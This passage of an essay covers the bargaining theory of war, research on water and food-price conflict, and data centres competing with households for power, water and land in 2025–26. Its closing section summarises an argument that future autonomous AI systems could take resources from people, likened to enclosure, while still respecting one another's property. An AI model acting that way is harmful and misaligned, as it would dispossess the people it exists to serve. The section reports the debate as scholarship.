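Suppose two groups want the water in a reservoir, which is worth 100. The stronger group would win a fight 70 per cent of the time, and fighting would cost each side 10. On average the stronger side would get 70 − 10 = 60 from a fight, and the weaker side 30 − 10 = 20. Any split that gives the stronger side between 60 and 80 therefore leaves both better off than fighting. If V is the value of the resource, p the stronger side's chance of winning, and c₁ and c₂ what fighting costs the stronger and weaker sides, the range is:

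pV − c₁ < stronger side's share < pV + c₂

The width of this range equals the total cost of fighting, which here is 20. If a drought halves the reservoir's value to 50, the stronger side's share must lie between 25 and 45. Both sides have less, but the range of deals is still 20 wide.

A desperate group may still prefer to fight. If each group needs 30 to survive, no division of 50 can save both, and a 30 per cent chance of winning everything may look better than certain death. Powell points out in *War as a Commitment Problem* that both sides would still do better to draw lots with the same odds and avoid the damage of fighting. But the losers would have to honour the result, which in this example would mean starving.

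The same problem arises when the disputed thing can't be divided. Fearon thought that cash or a lottery could usually settle such disputes, and mentioned Mafia bosses who apparently shared out construction contracts by drawing lots. Powell compared these settlements to binding arbitration, which saves both parties the cost of a lawsuit but is useless if the loser can ignore the ruling.

Two sides can also fail to reach a deal because they disagree about who would win. If the weaker group believes that it has a 60 per cent chance of winning, it will want at least 50, while the stronger group still wants 60. Sharing information may not settle the disagreement, because each side gains by exaggerating its strength, and proving its real strength might reveal its plans. Before their war in 1904, Japan had better information about both armies than Russia did. Fearon argues that Russia refused to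 compromise partly because it underestimated Japan, and that Japan could not correct the mistake without giving away its advantage.

*Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2024) distinguishes uncertainty about strength from uncertainty about how much the other side minds fighting. If both sides know that one has a 70% chance of winning, a mediator can propose a 70–30 split, and both will prefer it to war however little they mind fighting. But if each side knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't, no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace, even when a court would enforce the agreement.

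### When the stronger side is still getting stronger

Now suppose that the reservoir yields 100 a year for five years and one fight would settle who gets the yield for all the remaining years. The stronger side's chance of winning is 70 per cent today but will rise to 90 per cent after the first year. Both sides know this, and fighting still costs each of them 10.

If the weaker side fights now, it can expect 30 per cent of 500, less 10, which is 140. If it waits, it can get at most the whole 100 in the first year. The remaining four years' water is worth 400, and fighting for it then would yield only 10 per cent of 400, less 10, which is 30. If the stronger side sets the later terms, it has no reason to offer more than that. The weaker side can therefore get at most 130 by waiting, so it fights now.

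Both sides would have preferred a different deal, in which the weaker side received 30 every year. The weaker side would get 150 in total and the stronger side 350, compared with 140 and 340 from fighting. But after the first year, the stronger side could break the agreement and leave the weaker side with a total of 30 over the remaining four years, instead of 120. The commitment problem is that the stronger side would gain 90 by doing this, and the weaker side can foresee it.

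The result depends on who sets the later terms and how fast power shifts. In each case in the table, fighting now is worth 140 to the weaker side.

| Stronger side's chance of winning after the first year | Who sets the later terms | Most that peace can promise the weaker side | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 70% | Stronger side | 210 | Deal |
| Rises 5 points a year to 90% | Stronger side | 190 | Deal |
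| Jumps to 90% | Stronger side | 130 | Fight |
| Jumps to 90% | Weaker side | 150 | Deal |
| Jumps to 95% | Weaker side | 130 | Fight |

A gradual rise to 90 per cent does not cause a fight, because the weaker side keeps enough bargaining power each year to protect itself in the next. Powell finds that the danger comes from shifts in power that are both large and rapid. He shows that the same condition explains fighting in models of coups, civil wars and wars between states.

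Fearon says that a declining state fears "the peace it will have to accept" once its rival has grown stronger, so the weaker side in these cases isn't necessarily afraid of being attacked. He gives the example of the war over Kuwait, which he thinks aimed to stop Iraq from gaining enough oil to dictate prices. A town that expects to have no influence once an AI company has built its own power supply would have a similar reason to act early, though it could usually do so without fighting.

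Concessions can also cause the shift in power. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some small islands that Stalin seems to have wanted to defend Leningrad. The Finns feared he would use them to demand more, and the two countries fought a war that, in Fearon's view, both clearly wished to avoid. Baliga and Sjöström call this problem Ethelred's trap, after the English king who paid Danish invaders to leave and so made them richer. Conceding land or energy carries the same risk, because whoever gets them can use them to become stronger.

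### What a court or guarantor changes

A court could make the promise of 30 a year reliable by imposing a penalty of more than 90 for breaking it. If the court punished only half of all breaches, the penalty would have to be more than 180. An outside guarantor could do the same by holding a deposit that the stronger side would lose if it broke the promise.

A much weaker court would be enough if the stronger side gave up water early. Suppose it gives up all the water in the first year and promises 11 a year after that. The weaker side gets 144, which is more than it could expect from fighting, and the stronger side keeps 356. Breaking the promise would then gain the stronger side only 14, so a penalty of 15 would prevent it. The stronger side could also avoid a fight by limiting its growth. If its chance of winning rose only to 85 per cent, the weaker side could count on 150 from peace, even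 without a court.

Fearon compares states to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace but cannot trust each other without an effective sheriff. In a well-ordered country, the government fills that role by making organised violence dangerous for anyone who tries it. But this does not help if one side can replace the government. Powell notes that one Congress cannot bind the next, so a group that expects to lose its political influence may distrust a law even where the courts work well today.

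The theory is better at explaining why wars are possible than at predicting them. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that whether a particular dispute ends in war is largely a matter of chance. The theory also treats each side as a single, calculating actor, though Fearon accepts that irrational leaders matter, as do leaders who gain from a war while others suffer the harm. The gunman in Indianapolis had no prospect of winning anything by force, so a theory of bargaining explains little about him.

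### Scarcity in the historical record

The political scientist Thomas Homer-Dixon made the best-known case that scarcity leads to violence. In *Environmental Scarcities and Violent Conflict* (1994), he concluded from case studies of several developing countries that shortages of farmland, water and forests were already contributing to violence there. He found little sign that these shortages caused wars between countries. More often, they made people poorer, drove them to migrate, and weakened governments, which made ethnic clashes and rebellions more likely.

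One of his cases shows how much depends on the law. In the 1980s, new dams on the Senegal River promised to make irrigation possible, which raised the value of the land along the river. Mauritania's ruling elite rewrote the land laws in a way that took rights from the black Mauritanians who farmed there. Ethnic violence followed this dispute over ownership in 1989, killing hundreds of people in Mauritania and Senegal, and Mauritania expelled tens of thousands.

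Nils Petter Gleditsch, in *Armed Conflict and the Environment* (1998), objected that research like Homer-Dixon's looked at places with both scarcity and violence, so it could not show how often scarcity ended peacefully. Homer-Dixon also counted unequal distribution as a form of scarcity. On that definition, a law that takes land from one group and gives it to another creates scarcity, so it is hard to separate the claim that scarcity causes violence from the claim that unjust institutions do.

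Research on shared rivers avoids the first problem by counting cooperation as well as conflict. For *International waters*, Wolf, Yoffe and Giordano (2003) tried to collect every reported event of either kind between nations. A companion paper by Yoffe, Wolf and Giordano, *Conflict and Cooperation over International Freshwater Resources*, describes 1,831 events between 1948 and 1999. They scored each one from −7 (a formal declaration of war over water) to +7 (a voluntary union of countries over water). About 67 per cent of the events were cooperative and 28 per cent involved conflict. More than half of all events were only verbal exchanges. No country had formally declared war over water. *Conflicto y cooperación en la gestión de las cuencas internacionales* (Wolf, 2018) contrasts 37 violent disputes with 157 treaties.

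Yoffe and colleagues found no significant link between the amount of water per person and relations over a river, and dry regions were not substantially less cooperative than most others. Very dry years were slightly more cooperative than wet ones, though they had rainfall records for only 11 basins. According to the Wilson Center, Wolf explains the cooperation in dry regions by saying that "aridity leads to institutions to help manage aridity". If so, scarcity may look harmless partly because people have already built institutions to deal with it.

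People do sometimes kill each other over water. In June 1999, herdsmen in a village in western Mali refused to let a Mauritanian horseman use a watering hole. He returned with members of his clan, and their attack and the retaliation killed 13 people. Yoffe and colleagues left out disputes within a single country, so their figures probably miss many local fights of this kind. Such fights are closer to what Homer-Dixon described than wars between states are.

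Yoffe and colleagues proposed that conflict becomes more likely when a river basin changes faster than its institutions can absorb. A large dam is one such change. Among basins with many dams, those with treaties had an average cooperation score of 4.2, compared with 2.5 for those without. Pairs of countries that signed treaties had been no more cooperative beforehand than pairs that never signed one, with scores of 2.5 and 2.6 respectively.

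The difference in scores between dammed basins with and without treaties is some of the best evidence that rules can reduce conflict, but it is weaker evidence than the size of the difference suggests. Yoffe and colleagues compared the averages without a statistical test. They left out each basin's first treaty but apparently counted any later ones as highly cooperative events, which would raise the scores of basins with treaties. Countries may also sign treaties when they are ready to end a dispute anyway.

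When the British Empire and the Soviet Union broke up, rivers that one government had managed suddenly crossed several countries, and those regions had much more conflict over water than the rest of the world. The rivers had not changed, so a shortage of water was not the obvious cause. But the end of an empire changes borders, armies and trade at the same time, and any of these changes might make neighbours less friendly.

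The idea has not yet made conflict easy to predict, either. The earlier work identified 29 river basins at risk of conflict. A later forecast in Climate Diplomacy's *Can We Forecast Where Water Conflicts Are Likely to Occur?* identified 44, and only six basins were on both lists. Institutional capacity is difficult to measure before a crisis, and inferring it from whether violence broke out is circular.

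Newer work still emphasises institutions. Turgul (2024) describes a growing literature on how shared rivers make countries depend on one another, which can encourage them to cooperate, possibly on other matters too. In *Assessment of transboundary river basins for potential hydro-political tensions*, Petersen-Perlman, Sproles and colleagues map where new dams and diversions could strain relations, and weigh that risk against the treaties and river organisations that might help. New Security Beat (2023) reports that some basins still have neither a treaty nor a river organisation.

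### What experts on climate and conflict agree on

Droughts and heat can also create scarcity within a country. Mach, Kraan and colleagues (2019), in *Climate as a risk factor for armed conflict*, tried to settle a long dispute about whether this leads to war. They interviewed 11 experts who had disagreed about the evidence, including Fearon, for six to eight hours each and then brought them together for two days. All 11 also co-wrote the paper.

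The experts' best estimates were that climate had influenced between 3 and 20 per cent of the risk of armed conflict within countries over the past century. They ranked low economic and social development, weak governments, inequality between groups, and a recent history of violence as especially important causes. On average, they thought climate had substantially raised the risk in about 5 per cent of past conflicts. They put the chance of a substantial increase in risk at 13 per cent if the world warms by 2°C and 26 per cent if it warms by 4°C, assuming societies stay as they are.

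These numbers are informed opinions, and the experts were least certain about climate's influence. In *Climate, armed conflict and the problem of attribution slippage*, Hulme criticises the paper for being unclear about whether it attributes conflict to climate or to climate change. A drought that would have happened without climate change counts only as an effect of climate. The distinction matters less for the question of scarcity, because a failed harvest leaves people equally hungry whatever caused it.

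### The food price rise of 2007–08

When people compete over rivers or during droughts, they want the water for the same use, but in 2007 and 2008 people who needed crops for food competed with demand for car fuel. The International Monetary Fund's index of food prices rose 130 per cent between January 2002 and June 2008, with much of the rise in the last 18 months. During those years the United States and the European Union were subsidising biofuels, and American law required fuel companies to use increasing amounts of them. By 2007 about a quarter of the American maize crop went to make ethanol.

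Growing maize for ethanol could raise the price of other foods by taking up land used to grow them. In *A Note on Rising Food Prices* (2008), the World Bank economist Donald Mitchell reports that American farmers planted 23 per cent more land with maize in 2007 and 16 per cent less with soybeans, and that soybean prices then rose sharply. Solar panels and data centres built on farmland could also raise food prices.

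Estimates of how much biofuels contributed range from about 3 per cent to 75 per cent:

- The White House's Council of Economic Advisers attributed about 3 per cent of a year's rise in world food prices to maize ethanol, counting mainly its direct effect on the price of maize.
- Mark Rosegrant of the International Food Policy Research Institute, in *Biofuels and Grain Prices* (2008), compared actual biofuel growth with a simulation in which it had continued at its pace of the 1990s. He attributed 30 per cent of the rise in grain prices between 2000 and 2007 to the faster growth.
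- Mitchell attributed 70 to 75 per cent of the rise in food prices since 2002 to biofuels and their consequences, among which he included low stocks, changes in land use, speculation and export bans.

These figures cover different years and foods, so they contradict each other less than they seem to. Mitchell estimated the effect of energy costs and the weak dollar and attributed the rest to biofuels, which makes his figure an upper estimate. Speculators and governments might have reacted much the same way to another cause of rising prices.

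Rice is the clearest example of governments adding to the price rise. Its price in Thailand, the largest exporter, rose from less than $400 a tonne in January 2008 to around $1,000 in the spring, although hardly anyone makes fuel from rice and there had been no major harvest failure. India and Vietnam had restricted exports to protect their own consumers, and importers such as the Philippines hurried to buy what was left. As in Bengal in 1943, rules that protected people in one place left others with less. Prices began to fall in late May, after word spread that Japan might release its stored rice.

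The price rise threatened the poorest households most. If food prices rose by half, a family that spent 60 per cent of its income on food would have to spend 90 per cent to buy the same food, while a family that spent 10 per cent would need only 15. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization estimated that the rise had made 75 million more people hungry in 2007. In 2012 it revised its methods and found that hunger had increased less than it first estimated, partly because many governments had shielded their people from world prices.

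Protests and riots broke out in dozens of countries. In Haiti, which imported most of its rice, at least five people died in riots in April 2008, and the senate dismissed the prime minister. In Cameroon, a taxi strike over fuel prices grew into riots that killed about 40 people, by the government's count. The crowds were also angry about President Paul Biya's plan to remove his term limit, so food prices were only part of the cause.

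Later research tested the link over longer periods. In *Rising Food Prices, Food Price Volatility, and Social Unrest* (2015), Marc Bellemare counted news reports of food-related unrest around the world for each month from 1990 to 2011. Unrest can raise food prices, so he used natural disasters to isolate price changes that unrest did not cause. He found that higher prices led to more unrest but more volatile prices did not. He assumed that disasters affect unrest only through food prices, which may not be quite true, since people also protest when a government handles a flood badly. His worldwide totals also cannot show why people rioted in one country and not in another.

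*Global Food Prices, Regime Type, and Urban Unrest in the Developing World* (2015), by Cullen Hendrix and Stephan Haggard, covers 55 large cities in Africa and Asia from 1961 to 2010. When world food prices were high, cities in democracies had more unrest than cities under autocracies. Hendrix and Haggard give two reasons: people in democracies are freer to protest, and autocrats more often keep food cheap for city-dwellers, who are well placed to threaten their rule. But "unrest" includes peaceful demonstrations as well as riots, so a democracy could have more unrest without more violence. If the protests win cheaper food, that suggests people can get a settlement within the rules.

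### Whether institutions or wealth keep the peace

Rich countries usually have stronger courts and better welfare systems as well as more money, so their lower rate of violence does not show which of these matters. Mach and colleagues say low development is one of the best predictors of civil war, but it may be a proxy for something else. Poverty could make it easier to recruit rebels, or it could be common in countries with weak governments. They also warn that it is hard to establish the effect of factors that change slowly, including development and the strength of the state.

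Richer countries were somewhat more cooperative over rivers, but income per person accounted for only about 5 per cent of the differences between countries. The treaty comparison is more useful for judging institutions, because it includes how the same pairs of countries behaved before they signed. But it doesn't rule out that institutions only reflect power, since a powerful country may sign only treaties it would have followed anyway.

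Institutions clearly affected who got food during the price rise, through biofuel mandates and export bans that governments could have repealed within weeks. It is less certain that better institutions would have prevented the riots, because governments that kept food affordable generally needed money, grain reserves or crops of their own as well as good rules. The research therefore supports premise 2, on scarcity, better than premise 5, on reliable settlements.

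### Hunger without violence

People can lack what they need even when there is no violence. In the reservoir example, suppose the stronger side's chance of winning rises to 95 per cent. A fight is then worth 5 − 10 = −5 to the weaker side, so it is better off accepting nothing. If it has no other water, its members may die without anyone having used force. A court that reliably protected the stronger side's title to the reservoir would make that outcome more secure.

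Hunger can also make people less able to fight. Mach and colleagues note that scarcity may reduce conflict when people must spend more time finding food, or when an armed group cannot feed itself. If we judged the severity of hunger by counting food riots, Haiti in 2008 could look worse than the Bengal or Chinese famines, which killed millions.

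## Data centres and households in 2025 and 2026

AI's competition with households for resources is so far small nationally but large in some places. The International Energy Agency estimated that the world's data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5 per cent of all consumption, and AI accounted for only part of that. The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* (2026) cites a Harvard-led estimate that 403 American "hyperscale" data centres, the largest kind, used about 82 terawatt-hours in a year, or about 2 per cent of the country's electricity. But data centres cluster, and nearby households share power lines, rivers and housing markets with them.

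### Electricity, connections, water, land and chips

PJM Interconnection runs the grid and the wholesale electricity market for about 67 million people in 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, D.C. In 2025, it forecast that peak demand would grow by 32 gigawatts between 2024 and 2030, with data centres accounting for 30 gigawatts of that growth. A single campus can use more power than a town. Kern (2026), in *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*, reports that the research group Epoch AI estimates that six finished buildings in Abilene, Texas, total 618 megawatts. That is more than four times the winter peak of the utility that serves Lake Tahoe.

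Companies also compete for permission to connect to the grid. By August 2026 the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, had requests for more than 474 gigawatts, over five times the state's record demand. Some were duplicates from companies that had applied in several places. According to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*, ERCOT put 204 projects totalling 66 gigawatts in its top tier in September and excluded 373 projects totalling 302 gigawatts from its first group study. The top tier is nearly three quarters of record demand. Households that already have a connection don't have to compete for one, but they may have to pay for power stations and lines that planners order for data centres that companies never build.

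Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centres directly consumed about 17 billion gallons of water in 2023. The power stations that supply them use more. The country withdraws 17 billion gallons from rivers, lakes and wells in under an hour and a half, but a single large site can strain a small town's supply. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) describes a Kansas measure that places a ten-year ban on data centres using more than 100,000 gallons a day, roughly what 330 American households use.

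A thousand data-centre campuses of 1,000 acres each would cover about 0.1 per cent of American farmland, but a single campus can replace several farms in the same village. Construction can also affect housing. Kern reports that rents in Abilene have risen nearly 50 per cent, though the campus there may not be the only reason.

Data centres and households compete for memory chips, which phones and home computers also need. In December 2025 Micron, one of the three companies that make most of the world's memory, announced that it would close its consumer brand, Crucial, to serve larger customers such as data centres. Higher memory prices make laptops more expensive, but they threaten households much less than losing water or heating would.

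### How a data centre raises other people's bills

In the wholesale market, generators usually receive the price of the most expensive plant needed at that moment, so extra demand can raise the price of all the power sold. Utility Dive reports that wholesale power in PJM cost $67 billion in 2025, up 54 per cent from 2024. Fuel prices and weather also affect that total.

PJM also holds capacity auctions, usually three years ahead, in which it pays power plants to be available when demand is highest. A few extra megawatts of demand can raise the price for everyone. Suppose households need 100 megawatts, and existing plants will provide them for $30 per megawatt per day. A data centre then needs 5 more, and the cheapest remaining plant charges $270. Because every plant receives the same price, the households' daily cost rises from $3,000 to $27,000. The data centre pays $1,350 a day and uses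 less than 5 per cent of the capacity.

Actual prices rose by about as much. The table uses the auction prices in *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026), which New Jersey's utility regulator published, to calculate the cost for a household that draws 3 kilowatts when the grid is busiest. Each delivery year begins in June.

| Delivery year | Price per megawatt-day | Monthly cost at 3 kilowatts |
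|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | $2.64 |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | $24.63 |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $30.04 |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $30.43 |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $29.66 |

Energy News Beat's *Who Pays for the Data Center's Power Plant?* (2026) reports that in June 2025 New Jersey's regulator called capacity prices "the main driver" of increases of $22.67 to $28.02 a month in electricity bills. Bills changed much less in some other places. For 2026/27, Maryland's consumer advocate expected an increase of $2.50 a month for customers of the utility Pepco and a fall of $3.36 for those of BGE, after credits.

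Households also help pay for new transmission lines. *Maryland Ratepayers Are Paying for Data Centers Built Elsewhere* (Phillips, 2026) describes a complaint that the same advocate, David Lapp, filed with the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates wholesale electricity. Lapp claims that PJM's rules assign Maryland $2 billion in capital costs for lines that data centres made necessary, adding about $1.6 billion to bills over ten years. He said that "hardly any of these data centers are located in Maryland."

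### How much of the increase data centres caused

Joseph Bowring, PJM's independent market monitor, attributes to data centres $6.3 billion of the $16.4 billion in charges from the July 2026 auction, and $29.4 billion (46 per cent) of the $63.6 billion from the last four auctions together. He gave these figures to Utility Dive by email before publishing his full analysis. In earlier reports, he compared the actual results with what the auctions would have cost without the data centres that existed or that PJM expected.

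This method can show that data centres raised the price, but not that they were the only cause. In the example with 105 megawatts, removing the data centre would bring the price back to $30, but so would adding a 5-megawatt plant whose owner would accept $30. One could therefore attribute the whole increase to either the extra demand or the missing plant. PJM's *2027/2028 BRA Reserve Target Shortfall Report* lists both a surge in data-centre demand and delays in global supply chains as causes. A clean-energy trade group quoted by Heatmap says that PJM's queue for connecting new power plants had in effect been closed for nearly four years.

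One other detail lowers the estimate and another raises it. Customers do not pay the full $16.4 billion at auction prices, because some suppliers own power plants or have bought capacity under separate contracts (PJM 2026). But a price cap held the July price at $325. Phillips reports that PJM simulated the auction without the cap and got a price of $554.72 and a total of $29.7 billion. Bowring's figures imply that the auction would have cost about $10 billion without data centres. If so, data centres would have added nearly $20 billion without the cap.

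But when researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle compared states, they found that electricity prices between 2019 and 2024 tended to rise less where demand grew more. One reason is that the cost of a grid is largely fixed. If a grid costs $100 million a year and delivers a billion kilowatt-hours, it has to charge 10 cents per kilowatt-hour to cover its costs. If a new customer buys another 250 million kilowatt-hours and needs no new lines, the charge falls to 8 cents. If that customer needs new lines that cost $50 million a year, the charge rises to 12 cents.

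Both findings can be right, because the state comparison ends in 2024, before PJM's higher capacity prices reached bills in June 2025. The comparison would also miss costs that cross state borders, such as the higher prices Maryland customers pay when data centres open in Virginia. The state results are good evidence that data centres do not always raise prices, but they do not contradict Bowring's account of a region that has run short of power plants.

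### Making large users pay

Several kinds of rule are meant to keep these costs away from households. In 2025 Ohio's regulator approved a tariff that requires large new data centres served by the utility AEP Ohio to pay for at least 85 per cent of the capacity they reserve, for up to 12 years. If a company reserves 100 megawatts and uses 40, it still pays for 85, so other customers are less likely to pay for equipment that the company asked for but did not use. After the tariff was approved, the capacity that companies sought from AEP Ohio fell by more than half.

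Texas passed a law in 2025, Senate Bill 6, that makes large electricity users prove they control a site, pay for most of the grid upgrades they need, and accept being cut off in an emergency. Regulatory staff have since proposed a standard contract under which a data centre would pay the whole cost of its connection. The public can comment on the proposal until 14 December 2026.

In PJM, the dispute has reached much higher levels of government. In January 2026, two members of President Trump's cabinet and the governors of all 13 states signed a statement of principles, Heatmap reports. PJM was not invited to the signing. The statement called for a special "backstop" auction by September to buy about $15 billion of new power generation under 15-year contracts. Data centres that had neither arranged their own supply nor agreed to cut their use at busy times would pay, "whether they show up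 and use the power or not".

Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies made a similar pledge at the White House in March. Bowring said they could not keep it under PJM's rules, because data centres and households buy capacity in the same auction. He wanted a separate auction for data centres, but PJM kept the main one. In July that auction fell 6,831 megawatts short of what PJM needed for reliability. Only about 525 megawatts of new or upgraded capacity cleared, according to Power Magazine. PJM proposed to buy the missing amount through the backstop.

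PJM has not yet held its backstop auction. On 29 September FERC accepted most of the plan but suspended it for five months. According to National Law Review's *FERC Suspends PJM's Reliability Backstop Auction* (2026), FERC worried that PJM's formula might overlook new data centres already included in its basic forecast, which would leave other customers paying for them. The Department of Energy then made a filing urging PJM to make large users pay. According to Howland's *DOE Presses PJM On Ratepayer Protections From Large Load Costs* (2026), this was apparently the department's first such filing in at least five years.

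PJM (2026) filed a revised plan on 29 October. It would divide the cost among areas according to how much demand from large users grows between summer 2026 and 2028/29. Bidding would open on 1 March 2027 and PJM would publish the results on 10 May. The new plants would have until 2032 to start operating, so households would wait years for much of the extra supply.

The purchase may also be much smaller than planned. Utilities have lowered their forecasts for large users, and analysts at the bank Jefferies think PJM might need to buy as little as 630 megawatts (Howland, 2026, *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*). At the highest average price the plan allows, 6,831 megawatts would cost $1.38 billion a year and 630 would cost about $128 million. Lower forecasts save money if the data centres never arrive, but if they do, PJM will be short of power again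 and everyone will share the cost through the main auction.

Even a fair division between areas would not guarantee that data centres pay, because PJM charges the companies that supply electricity in each area, and state regulators influence how those companies divide the charge among their customers. Six grid operators have proposed new rules for large users, including deposits and contracts to recover costs. Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026) notes that the proposals use similar tools but do not amount to a national tariff.

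Some companies avoid the grid by building their own power plants. Kern mentions a plant that Chevron is building in West Texas to supply Microsoft without a grid connection. This spares households the cost of new transmission lines and doesn't affect the regional capacity price. But the plant still burns gas that other people could use, and its neighbours breathe its exhaust. The public also loses some bargaining power, because a utility regulator cannot set conditions on a grid connection that the company doesn't need.

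### Nobody owned the spare capacity

The economists Beraja and Yuchtman (2025) argue in *Generalized Disruption* that disputes like these end up in courts and councils because AI makes some inputs valuable before the law has settled who has a right to them. For example, The New York Times sued OpenAI for training its models on the newspaper's online articles without a licence, and OpenAI replied that copyright law allows this as "fair use". The question mattered much less before such articles became valuable for training AI. Beraja and Yuchtman expect more lawsuits over such inputs, followed by political conflict about who gets the income from them.

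They do not discuss electricity or water. Rights to farmland are usually clear, so a company that wants a field can buy it, and the farmer can refuse. But nobody owned the spare capacity that kept PJM's prices low in 2024. Households benefited from it for years but had no right to keep it, so data centres could use it up without buying anything from them. Neighbours of a new site are in a similar position, because they are not party to the sale and may have no clear right to stop the noise. They can ask a council to change the zoning or a regulator to change the rates.

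It is also unclear who should lose power first in a shortage. PJM proposed letting data centres connect without bringing new supply if they agreed to reduce their use before an emergency. FERC rejected this in October, partly because it would intrude on the states' authority over retail rates, according to T&D World's *Largest US Grid Operator PJM Triggers ‘Maximum Gen Alert’*. FERC did approve a register of users that need 50 megawatts or more, which lets PJM find out where they are.

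Clearer rights would make such disputes easier to settle, but they might not help households. Households might have to pay data centres to switch off on a cold evening if the law guaranteed data centres a constant supply, while the data centres would have to pay if households had the prior right. Beraja and Yuchtman suggest auctions and zoning for inputs such as airspace and radio spectrum, and governments are using both for data centres.

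### Pauses in Texas

Texas imposed two pauses on data centre approvals in 2026. On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centres waiting to connect to the grid. ERCOT, the grid operator, responded by pausing its group study and stopping approvals to switch on data centres of 75 megawatts or more. On 21 September Abbott told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits to data centres. KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026) reported that the August order could delay about 300 large projects but did not cover many others.

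The environmental agency resumed issuing permits on 16 November, before the audit was finished. The first of these permits appears to have gone to a $24 billion SpaceX project. By 28 November there was no public sign that the pause on grid connections had ended. ERCOT's reports are due by 10 December, and the state's utility commissioners plan to discuss them a week later. A pause puts the immediate burden on developers, who must wait, and gives the state time to separate real projects from speculative ones, but it does not determine who will pay for the grid afterwards.

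Abbott lost November's election to Gina Hinojosa, who takes office on 19 January and has called for a moratorium of her own. According to Energy News Beat's *Hinojosa Wants a Moratorium on New Data-Center Permits*, she does not think she can stop projects already approved. A bill with majority support in the state senate would set rules on cooling, water reporting and tax breaks from September 2027.

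### The votes of November 2026

Opponents of data centres won nearly every local ballot vote on the issue in 2026. By 4 November, voters had decided 47 local measures that year, and 46 of the results favoured tighter control, according to Ballotpedia's count, reported in *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026). *Data Centers on the Ballot* (National Law Review, 2026) puts the figure for 3 November alone at 40 of 41. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people, where voters rejected a requirement for public hearings on large industrial projects (Engadget, *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*).

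The measures ranged from complete bans to temporary pauses and limits on size, and many allowed data centres below 25 megawatts. In Sunbury, Ohio, a city of under 9,000 people where Amazon planned a $2 billion site, more than 78 per cent of voters backed such a limit. Common Dreams' *Big Tech and AI Data Centers Take Walloping* also reports that residents of Upper Sandusky, Ohio, nearly failed to get their measure on the ballot. Officials first told them they needed 155 valid signatures, then 212. The residents collected another 50 just before the deadline and qualified with 17 to spare.

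These places are not a random sample of the country. Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) says that citizens, not elected officials, had started more than half of the measures. People are more likely to organise a petition where they already oppose a project. Polls find smaller majorities against data centres. A survey by Ohio Northern University found that 55 per cent of Ohio adults opposed data centres in their communities, according to Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026).

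Local governments in several states went on to adopt or consider further limits:

- Boise, Idaho, approved a moratorium on very large data centres on 10 November, although it had no applications for any.
- The council in Edmond, Oklahoma, voted 5–0 to extend its moratorium until 30 June 2027.
- Memphis had already adopted a 135-day pause in October by 7 votes to 5, after an 18-month version failed in a 6–6 tie. Its council went on discussing permanent rules.
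- Marshalltown, Iowa, which had paused applications for four months in August, sent part of its proposed zoning rules back to a planning commission.

Amy Acton, who won the election for governor of Ohio, supported a statewide moratorium during her campaign. At least two more local votes were due in December, in Arkansas and North Dakota.

A local ban can keep away a data centre's noise and save farmland. But July's capacity price was the same throughout PJM, so if the company builds elsewhere in the region, Sunbury's households will pay just as much for capacity. State law may also protect already approved projects from a ban. National Law Review adds that existing data centres may be able to charge higher rents because they will face less new competition, so a ban can benefit companies that built early.

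Residents who refuse a data centre may also give up income. Oracle, which uses the Abilene campus, says the city will collect about $30 million a year from the campus even after a tax reduction. Company representatives promised 1,000 long-term jobs, but The Texas Tribune put the number of people needed to run the site at about 100. A town that expects 100 jobs has less to lose by refusing than one that expects 1,000.

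### Whether the losers accepted the result

Voters won these contests against much richer opponents. An activist group, Data Center Resistance, claims that technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1. That figure comes from one side of the dispute, but The New Republic reports that leading AI companies put millions of dollars into races in Ohio. Senator Jon Husted, whose opponent called him "the face of data centers", lost his seat there, though voters also had other reasons to choose between them.

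This is evidence for premise 4, that people's access to resources depends on political power, because AI investors could outbid households for electricity but had fewer votes. It is weaker evidence about the future, because the companies still needed permits, grid connections and local land, and ordinary people's votes may matter less if governments come to depend on AI.

Most opponents used petitions, hearings, lawsuits and ballots, though the shooting at Ron Gibson's home in Indianapolis was an exception. People might not stay peaceful if they had more to lose. For most households, the immediate effect was a higher bill or an unwanted building nearby. An extra $25 a month is a serious problem for a family already behind on its payments, since the utility may eventually cut off its service, but benefits or a discounted rate can cover that amount.

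PJM's shortage of reserves could become more dangerous. Blackouts are not certain, and PJM expects to have 14.7 per cent more capacity than its forecast peak in 2028/29. But that margin is below the standard PJM uses to limit serious shortages to about one in ten years. If a cold night forced PJM to cut supply, households would want to know why any data centre was still running, and there is not yet a clear answer in the rules.

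## Whether people and autonomous AI could settle disputes without force

People can sue the companies that own today's data centres or vote for measures against them, such as taxes, but they would have to deal with an autonomous AI directly. No such AI exists yet, so arguments about how one would behave rely on economic theory, game theory and analogies with how people have treated each other.

### Whether AI would respect people's property

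The economist Robin Hanson expects AI to develop gradually in many organisations, without any single system taking over. He thinks people could live well in such a world by owning a lot of resources. The AI systems would need property rules among themselves, and if they broke those rules to rob people, each would risk being robbed next by the others.

In *Biological humans and the rising tide of AI*, Slepnev replies that AI systems could take from people while still respecting other AI systems' property. He compares this to enclosure, when English landowners fenced off common land that villagers had shared. The landowners gained a lot from this, but would have gained much less by trying to take another landowner's land. He also points out that farming peoples took land from nomads by force rather than buying it.

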